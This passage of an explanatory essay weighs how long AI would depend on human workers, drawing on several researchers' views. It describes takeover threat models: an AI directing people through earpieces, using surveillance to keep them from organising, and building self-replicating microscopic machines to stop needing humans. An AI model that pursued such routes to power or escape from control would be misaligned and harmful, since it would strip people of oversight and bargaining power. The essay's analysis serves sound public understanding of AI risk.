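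Lee thinks the number of people needed will stay high. He and Cotra discussed a halfway stage in which AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are too scattered for a small group to do. Obedient workers in Nevada would be no help at a mine in Chile. He also hopes people would refuse to live like this.

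This is a real check on a secret or sudden takeover. *AGI is not a milestone* objects more generally that people often confuse an AI's capability with its power. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea that people will lose control once AI reaches some critical level of ability, because control also depends on where people use AI and what they let it do.

The check is weaker against an AI that already rules openly. Dictators have depended on the work of millions of people, many of whom would have preferred another government. These people often obeyed because refusing was dangerous and they couldn't organise. An AI that could watch everyone through cameras and speak to each person separately might make organising even harder.

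Refusing to work might also hurt people before it hurt the AI. Stopping work at chip factories would take years to have much effect, because existing chips would keep running until they wore out. Stopping work at power stations would affect the AI much sooner, but the same stations power hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators. As AI takes over more of the economy, people will depend on it more, so turning it off will do them more harm.

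### Handing it over

If some country allows full automation, as Binder expects, people could lose this protection without any AI taking it from them. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. It could turn that output into weapons and would need few soldiers to use them. Other governments would have a strong reason to automate too, even if they preferred to keep people in charge of industry.

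Binder worries mainly about the people who own or govern the machines. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped make rulers answer to them. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and Binder thinks full automation could put every government in that position. He does not consider this inevitable, because the same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American.

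He argues that even if AI always obeyed its owners, ordinary people would lose bargaining power as the owners stopped needing their work. This could begin long before AI was self-sufficient, because a government that still needed a million technicians could pay them well and ignore everyone else.

Binder and Karnofsky both expect people to do most of the work of making AI powerful, because it is profitable. The number of people AI depends on could therefore fall through millions of ordinary business decisions, without anyone choosing to give up control.

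### Machines the size of bacteria

All these forecasts assume that AI would replace people with robots and factories. Cotra thinks there may be a shorter route, in which a very intelligent AI in a data centre directs people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In the long run, she imagines AI running inside bacteria-like machines that could double in number within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

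Such machines would avoid most of the obstacles to self-sufficiency. They would need no EUV mirrors, gearboxes or freight ships, and each would contain everything needed to make another. They could also multiply fast. If a gram of them doubled every three hours, it would become a tonne in two and a half days, as long as material and energy didn't run out.

Microscopic things can copy themselves from simple chemicals, as bacteria do. But no bacterium can do the work of an AI chip, and nobody knows how to build a microscopic machine that could. Such a machine would have to compute, communicate with others like it, repair itself and reproduce. An AI could simulate many designs, but it would still have to test them in a laboratory, and people would have to carry out the experiments until it had robots good enough to do so.

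Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than people could solve these problems. Cotra finds it hard to argue that the chance of a quick solution is very low. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably work something out, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. As a comparison, he notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch.

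Self-copying microscopic machines are a much more speculative route than robots, since there is no prototype to improve and no production trend to extrapolate. They would also make Cotra's count of necessary people a poor warning that AI could soon do without them. The count would probably fall over years if robots took over one job after another, but with microscopic machines it might stay in the tens of millions until shortly before it reached zero.
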